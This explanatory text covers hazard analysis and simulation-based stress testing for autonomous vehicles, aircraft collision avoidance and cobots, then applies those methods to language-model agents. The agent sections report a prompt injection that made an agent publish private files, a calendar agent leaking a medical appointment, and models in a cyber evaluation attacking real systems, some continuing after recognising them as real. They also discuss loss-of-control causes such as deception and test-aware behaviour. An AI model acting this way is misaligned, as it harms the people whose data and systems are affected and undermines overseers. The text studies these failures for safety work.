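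The guidance suggests that a qualified and experienced person who is independent of the analysis review the list and the reasoning behind it. It also suggests that engineers do further analysis, such as simulating the operating scenarios to explore different situations, decisions and outcomes.

Engineers add the results to the safety case using an argument pattern, a reusable outline that they fill in for their own machine. Its top claim is that they have identified all the hazardous scenarios associated with the machine's operation. The table paraphrases the supporting claims. The last column, which assesses each claim, is not part of SACE.

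| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The analysts correctly analysed the decisions in all operating scenarios | Decision analysis report | People judge the outcomes, and may judge them differently |
| They adequately considered interactions with the environment | The same report | Anything missing from the domain model is missing here too |
| Validation gives confidence in the list | Validation report | Reviewers may share the analysts' assumptions |

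The claims about decisions and interactions depend on a report by the analysts whose work is in question, so only validation provides independent support. Even if all three claims are true, the top claim doesn't follow, because "adequately considered" is weaker than "all". When Hawkins and colleagues explain the pattern, they write that the scenarios have been "sufficiently identified", which engineers have a better chance of defending.

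Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety argument templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, suggest including the reasons for doubt in the argument. They call these reasons defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, such as a simulated collision that no listed scenario covers. An undercutting defeater is only a reason to doubt the claim, such as the discovery that the independent reviewer helped write the domain model.

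They also suggest building a counter-case meant to refute the claim. This would suit Activity 8, because a reviewer asked to find a missing scenario will probably look harder than one asked to approve a list.

### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for harm that occurs without a fault, sorts scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot can't detect glass doors and might drive into one. Until somebody thinks of glass doors, this is an unknown hazardous scenario. When a test reveals it, it becomes a known hazardous scenario. If engineers then add a sensor that reliably detects glass, the scenario is known and no longer hazardous.

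*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the standard's method as reducing the unknown hazardous area until no unreasonable risk remains. Discovering a hazardous scenario gives engineers the chance to prevent it, but the robot will still drive into the door until they change something.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Suppose 1,000 unknown hazardous scenarios each arise once in a billion hours of driving, and one other arises once in 100,000 hours. Together, the 1,000 scenarios arise once in a million hours. If the harm is equally severe, the single scenario carries ten times as much risk as the other 1,000 combined. A team that reports only how many scenarios it has discovered may therefore have missed most of the risk.

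Engineers evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly. For unknown scenarios, which they can't list, they have to show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. If harmful events occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λT). Setting this probability to 5 per cent gives

λ ≈ 3 / T.

A million hours without a harmful event would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of such events is below about three per million hours. Any change to the software weakens this result, because the earlier hours tested a different version of the system.

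The formula also requires the test hours to resemble ordinary service. Testing in deliberately awkward situations is better for discovering new scenarios, but engineers can't simply count those hours towards *T*, so they need one programme of tests to find scenarios and another to estimate the remaining risk. The standard requires monitoring after release, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the example of checking whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate.

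### Counting situations instead of lines of code

Software testers often measure what share of a program's lines their tests have executed. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, explain why this measure is not enough for an autonomous robot. They imagine a courier robot that leaves the road to avoid a pile-up, planning to stop on the grass, but the grass is covered in snow and the robot skids towards a group of children. If nobody wrote code or a requirement for snow, testers could cover every line and every requirement without testing the robot in snow.

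Situation coverage is the proportion of a defined set of external situations that the tests include. The analyst first lists the elements that can vary, such as terrain, weather, other road users and types of mission, then decides how to combine them. *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing* (Proma and Alexander, 2023) gives an example with 15 junction shapes and four kinds of road user: cars, bikes, lorries and pedestrians. Testing every pair takes 15 × 4 = 60 situations. If the tests include 45 of them, the coverage is 45/60, or 75 per cent. Adding three kinds of weather raises the total to 180.

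Alexander and colleagues distinguish macro situations, which testers can identify from the set-up, from micro situations, which testers must observe during a run. For example, a map with a parked car on the robot's route covers the macro situation "parked car", but the micro situation "overtakes a parked car" is covered only if the robot overtakes it. Macro coverage is easier to plan, but testers can score highly on it with undemanding runs in which the relevant elements never affect the robot.

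Every such count depends on the assumption that the machine behaves the same way, or at least fails the same way, in all situations the analyst treats as equivalent. Alexander and colleagues call this a uniformity hypothesis. If one test with a pedestrian at a T-junction stands for all pedestrians at T-junctions, a detector that misses people in dark coats may pass. The authors don't recommend relying on situation coverage alone, and they add that testing alone can't support a claim that dangerous software failures occur less than once in 10,000 hours.

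Tahir and Alexander generated the tests with a tool they built for CARLA, a driving simulator. The tool divides each condition, such as rainfall, into bins and counts how often each bin has appeared. Less-used bins are more likely to appear in the next run, so the tests cover the possible situations more evenly than random choice would.

Proma and Alexander tested whether this spread helps to reveal faults. Their simulated car approached a T-junction with another vehicle nearby and used a camera to decide when to brake. They deliberately introduced three faults:

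- The software required an 80 per cent probability before it accepted that it had detected a car, instead of the normal 70.
- It ignored cars over more of the image's edges.
- It treated a car as a danger only within 1.5 metres, instead of 2.5.

Tahir and Alexander had used more extreme versions of these faults, and random tests revealed more failures than coverage-based ones. Proma and Alexander expected subtler faults to reverse the result, but random testing again did better. Two earlier comparisons also found that coverage-based testing had no significant benefit in fault detection, although it covered more of the possible situations in the same computing time.

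Coverage may have done poorly because the bins didn't match the conditions that triggered the faults. A test with one junction and three faults is too small to be conclusive. Still, bias against the method is an unlikely explanation, because Alexander helped to propose it and co-wrote the comparison. Engineers can use coverage to find kinds of situation they haven't tested, but they shouldn't treat a high percentage as evidence that few faults remain.

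### The robot arm without a cage

In *SASSI*, Lesage and Alexander (2021) used simulation to check an existing safety analysis of a collaborative robot, or cobot, which works alongside people. An operator places small metal parts on a bench, and a robot arm carries them to a spot welder and back. In the factory, a walled cage keeps people away from the moving arm. In the simulation, the researchers removed the cage and relied on a sensor that stopped the arm when somebody entered its work area.

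They began with STPA and turned five of its results into conditions that software could monitor. Three were hazards: the arm exceeds its speed limit in either region, exceeds it close to something, or is involved in a collision. The other two were unsafe control actions: the arm moves while its work area is obstructed, or stops before reaching its target. Each condition had a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), with values in between when the arm came close to a limit. A guided search could then score each configuration by

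fitness = 10 × (sum of the hazard values) + (sum of the unsafe-action values).

The maximum was 10 × 3 + 2 = 32. The researchers ran 1,000 configurations with each of six search methods, varying the starting positions of the arm and operator and whether the arm's speed was restricted. Each batch took about five hours on a laptop.

The analysts had expected every hazard to follow an unsafe control action, but many didn't. Some involved the arm's speed, which neither monitored action covered. The larger STPA included unsafe actions related to speed, but only for particular movements that the simulation left out, and even those wouldn't have covered every case. In other runs, the operator collided with a stationary arm. The analysts hadn't listed the operator's movement as a control action because their diagram had no controller for the operator. Some of these collisions may have come from the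 starting positions, since the operator's position was fixed within each run, but the diagram was still incomplete.

The simulations also showed that the arm could reach outside its work area and hit the operator, and could hit someone at the bench even while staying inside that area. These results support using simulation to check a written analysis.

The guided searches did no better than random choice. All six methods triggered all five conditions and covered about 55 per cent of the pairs of their components. Full coverage was impossible because some pairs could not occur, such as the operator being at the bench and the welder at once. But the set-up was a poor test of guided search because it was so dangerous. Only one method found a single configuration with none of the five conditions. Lesage and Alexander conclude that a fair comparison would need a safer system, in which hazards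 are harder to find.

Proma and Alexander add that the search in this study aimed to find safety problems, not to achieve coverage. The results would therefore be hard to use in a safety case as evidence that the testing was thorough.

### Adaptive stress testing step by step

In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm controls whatever is uncertain in the machine's surroundings and looks for the most likely way to make the machine fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that a simulated driver can nearly always cause a crash by swerving into an oncoming car at the last moment. Engineers learn little from such a crash about how to improve the car being tested, and they want to know about the failures they are most likely to encounter.

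The engineers first need a simulator that contains the system under test and its surroundings. They define the failure to look for, such as a collision, and supply a probability model of the disturbances, which might include a pedestrian's movements, sensor errors or gusts of wind. Then the search proceeds as follows:

1. The simulator resets to its starting state.
2. The search algorithm picks a disturbance, and the simulator advances by one step.
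3. The simulator reports how likely the disturbance was, whether a failure occurred and how close the run came to one.
4. The run continues until a failure or a time limit.
5. The algorithm adds up its rewards, adjusts its choices and starts again.

The algorithm treats the system under test as a black box, needing no access to its code or internal state. In one version, the algorithm picks only the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so engineers can replay a failure exactly.

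Let *s* be the simulator's state, *x* the disturbance and p(x | s) its probability (or probability density, for continuous values). Let R_E be a fixed reward for a failure and *d* the distance by which the run missed one. The reward is

R(s, x) = R_E, if the run ends in a failure

R(s, x) = −d, if the run ends without a failure

R(s, x) = log p(x | s), at every earlier step.

Adding the logarithms of the probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, and that product is the likelihood of the whole sequence. If R_E is large enough, any failure scores higher than any safe run, and the most likely failure scores highest. Until the algorithm finds a failure, the miss distance helps by making a near miss score higher than a run in which nothing came close.

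Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian at a crossing. Each second, the pedestrian walks normally (probability 0.90), the pedestrian runs (0.08), or the car's sensor misses the pedestrian (0.02). R_E is 100 and *d* is in metres. The table compares three invented simulation runs of three seconds each.

| Disturbances | Probability | Ending | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, normal, normal | 0.729 | Car stops 3 m away | −0.3 − 3 = −3.3 |
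| Run, run, normal | 0.0058 | Collision | −5.2 + 100 = 94.8 |
| Normal, missed, normal | 0.0162 | Collision | −4.1 + 100 = 95.9 |

The algorithm would return the missed detection, which is nearly three times as likely as the pedestrian running for two seconds. If engineers changed the tracker so that one missed second no longer mattered, repeating the search might return the running pedestrian. This example has only 3³ = 27 possible sequences, so a computer could try them all. In a realistic simulation, each disturbance can take a continuous range of values over dozens of steps, so an exhaustive search is impossible.

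### The pedestrian at the kerb

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. The search controls two kinds of disturbance, the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and speed. The paper compares two search algorithms. Monte Carlo tree search builds a branching record of the disturbance sequences it has tried and returns more often to the promising branches. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. The table gives the number of simulator steps each algorithm needed.

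| Pedestrians | Tree search | Deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One, starting 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | 0.8 million |
| One, starting 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | 0.8 million |
| Two, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | 1 million |

(Koren and colleagues write that the neural network always needed less than 1 per cent as many steps, but by their own figures it needed about 43 per cent as many in the second case.)

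In the first and third cases, a pedestrian turned towards the car and walked into it. The researchers blame the pedestrian and accept that such collisions do not help a designer improve the car. In the second case, the pedestrian hardly had to do anything unusual. The car's software ignored anyone not yet in the road, so it reacted too late to someone approaching from the side. The researchers had deliberately used an unsafe driving model, so this result demonstrates the method rather than a flaw in a real car.

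The neural network also had a practical disadvantage, because it needed the simulator's internal state and a new search for each starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, redesigned the algorithm to address both problems.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that adaptive stress testing tends to find unhelpful failures, which are unavoidable or repeat the same types. They found a wider range of failures when they added knowledge about driving to the reward.

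### Near misses between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested a much more mature system, a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. Each advisory is a decision in the York sense, and giving none is also an option. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototype as compiled software whose internal state the researchers could not see. They defined failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

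They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found such near collisions in 18. In another 100 encounters with three aircraft, they found them in 25. The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to near collisions, and the algorithm then steered the aircraft towards them, so these figures are not accident rates. In large simulated datasets, later versions of ACAS X had between 17 and 54 per cent fewer near collisions than the system ACAS X was to replace.

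In one simulated encounter, ACAS X advised a pilot to climb. The pilot took five seconds to respond, and in that time the two aircraft crossed in altitude. The pilot's aircraft was now below the other and began to climb towards it. ACAS X later reversed the advice, but the pilot's second delay left too little time. The advice to climb may have been reasonable when ACAS X gave it, but it became dangerous because the aircraft crossed before the pilot acted.

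In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, the search found nothing, and Lee and colleagues say they can't tell whether no near collision was possible or the algorithm failed to find one. Formal verification can prove that a model of a system never fails, but the exhaustive check this requires becomes impractical for large models. Engineers who use search give up that guarantee to test the actual software. They can at least measure how good a search is by introducing known faults, as Proma and Alexander did, and counting how many the search finds.

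### What search adds to the tables, and what it lacks

Unlike a York decision table, search can handle continuous values and sequences of decisions. The ACAS X encounter depended on exact altitudes, the timing of a delay and two successive pieces of advice. An analyst could write a table row for it afterwards, but would probably not think of it beforehand.

Search also works for an end-to-end neural network with no identifiable decision points, because the algorithm needs only the network's behaviour in the simulator and a definition of failure. Engineers can also use search to explore what people around a machine might do. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (2021) describes a method that simulates feasible sequences of a worker's actions to estimate their risk, then adjusts the worker's movements to increase that risk. In *SCALOFT*, Proma,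 Hodge and Alexander (2025) apply the coverage approach to an autonomous drone in a mine, combining varied test cases with real-time monitoring for safety violations.

All of these results depend on the simulator. Lee and colleagues gave ACAS X noiseless sensors, so their search could not reveal a near collision caused by a noisy measurement. Errors in the simulator can also make a failure look more likely than it is. In some simulated encounters, an aircraft suddenly flew towards another as they were about to pass. Real pilots would have received an earlier traffic alert and would be less likely to do this, but the simulator didn't model the effect of those alerts.

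The definition of failure matters just as much. Koren and colleagues counted every collision, but suggest counting only those the car is responsible for. This would remove many unhelpful results, but it requires a formal rule for blame, and a rule that too rarely blames the car would hide real problems. A definition limited to collisions would also miss a robotaxi that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Engineers would find that failure only if they had already thought of it and included it in the definition.

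A search returns a sequence of events but doesn't explain it. Lee and colleagues grouped the near collisions by hand and found that most had several contributing factors, such as the two aircraft turning towards each other while the pilot was slow to respond. Engineers still need HAZOP, STPA or a similar method to work out why the machine made its choice.

### Returning a scenario to the decision table

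The pedestrian scenario from Koren and colleagues can illustrate how engineers bring a search result back into the written analysis. The engineers first replay the run and check that it could happen outside the simulator. It could, because people do walk towards crosswalks at an ordinary pace.

Next, the analyst looks for the decision point. The car's software was in effect checking whether there was a pedestrian in the road, and while the person was still on the pavement, the correct answer was "no". In a table based on that question, the car's belief matches the real state and continuing looks safe. The analyst would therefore need to add rows for a new question, such as "Is a pedestrian about to enter the road?"

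| Real state | Belief state | Option | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person about to enter | About to enter | Slow down | Correct |
| Person about to enter | About to enter | Carry on | Hazardous |
| Person about to enter | Not about to enter | Carry on | Hazardous |
| Person staying on the pavement | About to enter | Slow down | Inefficient, and hazardous if the car brakes sharply with traffic close behind |

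A rough calculation shows why the new question matters. Suppose the kerb is two metres from the centre of the lane, and the pedestrian starts two metres behind it and walks at 1.4 m/s. The pedestrian takes about 1.4 seconds to reach the kerb and another 1.4 seconds to reach the centre of the lane. A car travelling at 11.2 m/s covers about 16 metres in each of those periods. If it brakes gently at 3 m/s², it needs 11.2²/(2 × 3) ≈ 21 metres to stop. A car on course to meet the pedestrian there could stop in time if it began braking about 32 metres away, as the pedestrian started towards the kerb, but not if it waited until they stepped into the road, when it would be only about 16 metres away.

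The engineers can now write the hazardous scenario in the York form: the car approaches a crosswalk, a person is about to enter the road, and the car continues at its current speed. One possible requirement is that the car must track people beyond the kerb, which is essentially what Koren and colleagues recommend. The analyst should then check whether the same omission affects other decision points, such as junctions without a crosswalk.

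After changing the software, the engineers need to search again, because a car that slows for everyone near a kerb may cause rear-end collisions. They can use the differential version of adaptive stress testing that Lee and colleagues describe. It runs the old and new software in parallel and rewards the algorithm for finding likely sequences in which only the new version fails. If it finds a rear-end collision, the engineers need to add a feature to the table for the traffic behind.

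## Applying the analysis to software agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using other software. The model plans a step, calls a tool such as a file manager or an email program, reads the result and plans again. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a small agent that resolves calendar clashes. Its three tools list events, change them and send email. In the example, a user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues, even though every tool works and nobody has attacked the system.

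The York model of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting fits a software agent fairly well. The agent senses by reading files and tool results, and it acts by calling tools, so each call can be a decision point. The domain model contains files, accounts, networks and the people who rely on them. Most of the harm is lost data, leaked secrets or damage to other people's computers. Physical injury is less likely unless a tool controls a machine.

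A software agent may follow instructions in a document as if they came from its user, a problem that robots seldom have. Doshi and colleagues mention a case on the code-sharing site GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish them. In STPA terms, whoever wrote the instructions had become a second controller of the agent.

### An invented example: freeing disk space

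Suppose a research group asks an agent to free 200 gigabytes on a nearly full server. The agent finds a large folder called "survey_copy" that nobody has opened for a year. At the understanding point, the agent has to determine whether another copy of the data exists. At the decision point, it can delete the folder, move it to another disk, ask its owner or leave it alone.

| Option | Only copy, correctly identified | Only copy, taken for a duplicate | Duplicate, taken for the only copy | Duplicate, correctly identified |
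|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Hazardous: data lost | Hazardous: data lost | Safe by luck | Correct |
| Move | Safe if the other disk is reliable | Safe if the other disk is reliable | Safe but unnecessary | Safe but unnecessary |
| Ask | Correct | Safe if the owner checks | Safe but slow | Safe but slow |
| Leave | Safe until the disk fills | Safe until the disk fills | Safe until the disk fills | Safe until the disk fills |

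In the second column, the agent is mistaken about the data. For example, it might have been misled by the folder's name, or it might have found the same files under a second name that was only a link to the first. Deleting the folder would then empty both. In the first column, the agent has the facts right and deletes the data anyway, perhaps because the request was only about space.

The analyst would write up these hazardous scenarios:

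| Operating scenario | Environment state | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Agent frees disk space | The folder is the only copy | Delete |
| Agent frees disk space | The folder is the only copy, and a nightly job wipes the other disk | Move |
| Agent frees disk space | A running program needs the folder where it is | Move |
| Agent frees disk space | The disk will be full within an hour | Leave, or ask and wait |

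Only the first scenario comes directly from the grid. The others depend on three more features, and a full table for all four would have 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024 rows.

Let *p* be the probability that the folder is the only copy. If recreating the data takes 200 hours and answering a question takes the owner six minutes, asking is better than deleting whenever 200*p* > 0.1. The agent should therefore ask unless *p* is below 1 in 2,000. This calculation assumes that the owner checks before answering. Doshi and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests for confirmation stop paying attention to them. If the owner approves nine requests in ten without looking, asking prevents only a tenth of the losses.

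### Where the table strains

York analysts take a machine's options from the variables it controls. This works for a robot that controls its speed and direction. An agent with a command line has no comparable list, because it can run almost any program on the computer and write new ones. To free space, it might compress the folder, delete old logs or rent more storage at the group's expense. It might also delete the backups, which would free plenty of space but leave many other folders as the only copies of their contents. An analyst who listed four options for one folder would have missed this possibility.

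The belief column is also harder to fill in, because the model has no labelled variable for "duplicate" that an engineer can look up. Engineers can read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, though it may omit something that influenced the choice. They can also run the same task with and without a second copy and see whether the agent behaves differently. This comparison gives better evidence about the choice than about the belief behind it.

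Finally, the same input can lead to different choices, because language models usually select their words partly at random, so each row of the table needs a rate as well as a verdict. Suppose engineers run the only-copy case 300 times and the agent never deletes the folder. By the same statistical rule as for test hours, they can be 95 per cent confident that the deletion rate is below about 3/300, or 1 per cent. If agents met this situation 10,000 times a day, a 1 per cent rate would still mean 100 deleted folders a day.

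### Three models that mistook real systems for a simulation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a real case of mistaken context. Anthropic develops the Claude models and tests how well they can attack computer systems. In these tests, a model had to break into a fictional organisation's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Models then broke into the systems of three real organisations.

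| Model | Runs | What it took the targets to be | What it did as signs appeared that they were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Part of the exercise at first, and real systems later in all four runs | Carried on every time |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | A simulation, after it considered whether the internet was real | Carried on |
| Internal research model | 1 | A simulation for most of the run, then a real system | Stopped |

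The failure in the Mythos 5 run resembles a robot's failure to detect an obstacle. In its written reasoning, the model correctly judged that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. It did not reconsider this conclusion, and its actions affected 15 real systems.

The Opus 4.7 runs show how much the analysis depends on the wording of an understanding point. For the question "Is the target real?", the model eventually had the right answer in all four runs but still made the wrong choice. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. A more useful question would have been "Has the owner agreed to this test?" Security testers often attack real systems with permission, so consent matters more than whether the target is simulated. An analyst who included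 both questions would have 16 combinations of actual and believed answers for each option.

The people running the tests had the same mistaken belief as the models and passed it on in the prompt. An STPA analyst would draw these testers as controllers whose process model was wrong. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't act as their developers intend. It also emphasises that the models used an open connection and did not try to escape, whereas Nolan (2026), reporting for Fortune, wrote that they had broken out of the test environment. Anthropic's reading fits the start of each run well, but it is less convincing for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real system. Anthropic also accepts that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were not ideal behaviour, whatever it believed.

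This is the developer's own account, and when Anthropic published it, an outside review by the evaluation organisation METR was still under discussion. Anthropic notes that only the newest model stopped, but warns that the three incidents were not a controlled comparison. The total of 141,006 runs it reviewed is also little help in comparing the models, because the six runs are those that ended in a breach, and Anthropic doesn't report how many others reached a real system and turned back.

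### Grouping actions and limiting permissions

Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly stated which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the attacks. Such a prompt corrects the agent's belief, but engineers can also restrict what an agent can do when its belief is wrong.

For the disk-space agent, the engineers could sort actions by effect into reading, reversible changes, irreversible changes and sending data elsewhere. Deleting a folder, deleting a backup and overwriting a file all belong to the irreversible group, so a single rule for that group also covers irreversible actions that nobody listed. The engineers might then withhold permission to delete and let the agent move folders only to a holding area, where a separate program deletes them after 30 days. This would give the owner time to notice a mistake. The holding area would have to be on another disk, since otherwise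 the agent would free no space until the folders were deleted.

Grouping single actions doesn't catch harmful combinations. The calendar agent needs permission to read events and to send email, and the leak came from using one after the other. Doshi and colleagues therefore write rules about sequences of calls and the movement of information between them. They begin with a version of STPA, asking what the people affected value and how the agent could violate it, then sort the resulting rules into four tiers:

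- **Block:** private details may not go into an email to someone who isn't attending the event.
- **Require:** after each change, the agent must email every attendee.
- **Allow:** the first such email needs no confirmation.
- **Confirm:** the user must approve any private information in an email.

Software outside the model would check each call before it runs, so the model could not skip a rule. The check depends on accurate labels. If the calendar program labels a medical appointment as public, the block never applies.

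Doshi and colleagues checked the idea in Alloy, a modelling language with a tool that tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. The tool quickly found a leak in the model without the rules. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. The check covers a formal model of the agent's tools, and the researchers had yet to build the software that would enforce the rules on a working agent. They limit their proposal to agents with a narrow task because they think a general-purpose agent's scope is too wide for precise safety requirements. An agent with a full command line would probably fall outside that limit.

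### Adapting STPA to AI

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) is an early attempt to adapt STPA to systems that learn from data. It presents Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), a method developed on a Dutch system that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian program that learns to set insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. None of the three is an agent in the sense used here.

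The researchers produced a step-by-step guideline and nine control diagrams from the cases. They had to rethink the first step of STPA, in which analysts name the losses and hazards. They counted losses such as privacy and creativity as well as injury, and they drew the system's boundaries around the work of developing and using the model, not just the model itself. The search for unsafe control actions needed very little change. They allowed a component's role in the control diagrams to change. The sepsis warning, for example, is advice if doctors may ignore it but a controller if the hospital requires them to follow it. Their most relevant addition for agents is a type of loss scenario in which a system's abilities outgrow its safeguards after an update or a new use. For example, a new model might be able to find and empty a backup store that its predecessor never located.

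The lead author carried out the analyses, and her co-authors reviewed them. She also checked the hazards against published research and with experts. Students on a graduate course tried the guideline, and their comments helped improve it. This suggests that people can use PHASE, but nobody measured whether it reveals more hazards than another method.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) uses STPA to study how people could lose control of an AI system. In its diagram, the human is the controller and the AI is part of the controlled process. The paper includes a table of possible causes that analysts can use like HAZOP guidewords. Some causes concern the AI, which may have unintended goals and obey commands only when they don't interfere with those goals. Others concern people, such as an organisation that may depend on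 a system too heavily to switch it off, or may relax a safeguard because no accident has happened yet.

They tested the table on an imaginary intelligence agency whose software agents monitor chats for bomb threats. They found it straightforward to apply, but this is weak evidence because they had written it themselves. They didn't compare it with other methods, and they don't claim that it is complete. It doesn't cover groups of interacting agents, and they leave open whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than today's.

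*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the agents discussed here. It analyses a coding agent inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents, and treats the agent as a controller that writes code and runs commands. One unsafe control action in the analysis is running commands beyond the scope of the task, which would cover deleting backups to free disk space. Another is a human's stop order that reaches the agent too late. Where companies give a figure, the documents suggest that a person reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends. An agent making one call every five seconds could make 360 more calls in that time.

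They combined STPA with two related methods. They used the first to look for gaps in a planned system of control, and found that the published frameworks specify who can expand an AI's deployment but not who can reduce it. The second, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to harm. For example, reviewers who read the agent's explanation before its code may check only whether the two agree.

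Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, which they then verified, and a second instance to sort them into types. They warn that this may have skewed what they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool, an AI program that performs hazard analysis. The hazards it identifies include unlogged model calls and reports released with unresolved errors. The researchers turned these hazards into 29 principles with checks in the program's code.

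The coding-agent study produced candidate hazards that nobody has confirmed inside a real company. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts would draw a different control structure. They discarded two of their initial FRAM patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic, so the analysis did not support every concern they started with. Fillingham also worked on the 2025 table of causes, so the two works are not fully independent.

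### How well the methods transfer

There is a good case for using these methods on software agents. The calendar leak is the kind of harm they were designed to find, since no component failed and the danger lay in what the agent did in a particular context. Some of the work is also easier than with robots. A tool call is a discrete event that engineers can record and can stop before it takes effect. They can also copy a disk and repeat the folder test a thousand times without risking the original data. STPA also covers the people around the agent, and those people made the first error in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed. Testing the model alone would not reveal a late review or an internet connection that its testers didn't know about.

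There are equally serious doubts about applying the analysis to software agents. The York procedures depend on a domain model, and an analyst can survey a building much more thoroughly than everything a general-purpose agent might reach through a network. Measured rates also go out of date quickly because of frequent updates. A model might also act strategically against its controls, and Carlucci and colleagues point out that FRAM assumes nobody is doing so. The 2025 table lists deception as a cause, but an analyst who lists it still has to find a way to detect it. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the rates from testing will be too low.

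Barrett and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that organisations already control people who may deceive them and who know more than their managers. They concede that the comparison may be misleading because of an AI's speed and the scale on which it could deceive.

It would help to test the methods on past incidents, as researchers have done with STPA. They could give analysts the design of a cyber evaluation like Anthropic's, without mentioning what happened, and see whether anyone lists the possibility that the machine is online while the model has been told to treat everything as simulated. That possibility looks obvious now, so the researchers would need analysts who hadn't heard of the incident, or a less well-known incident.
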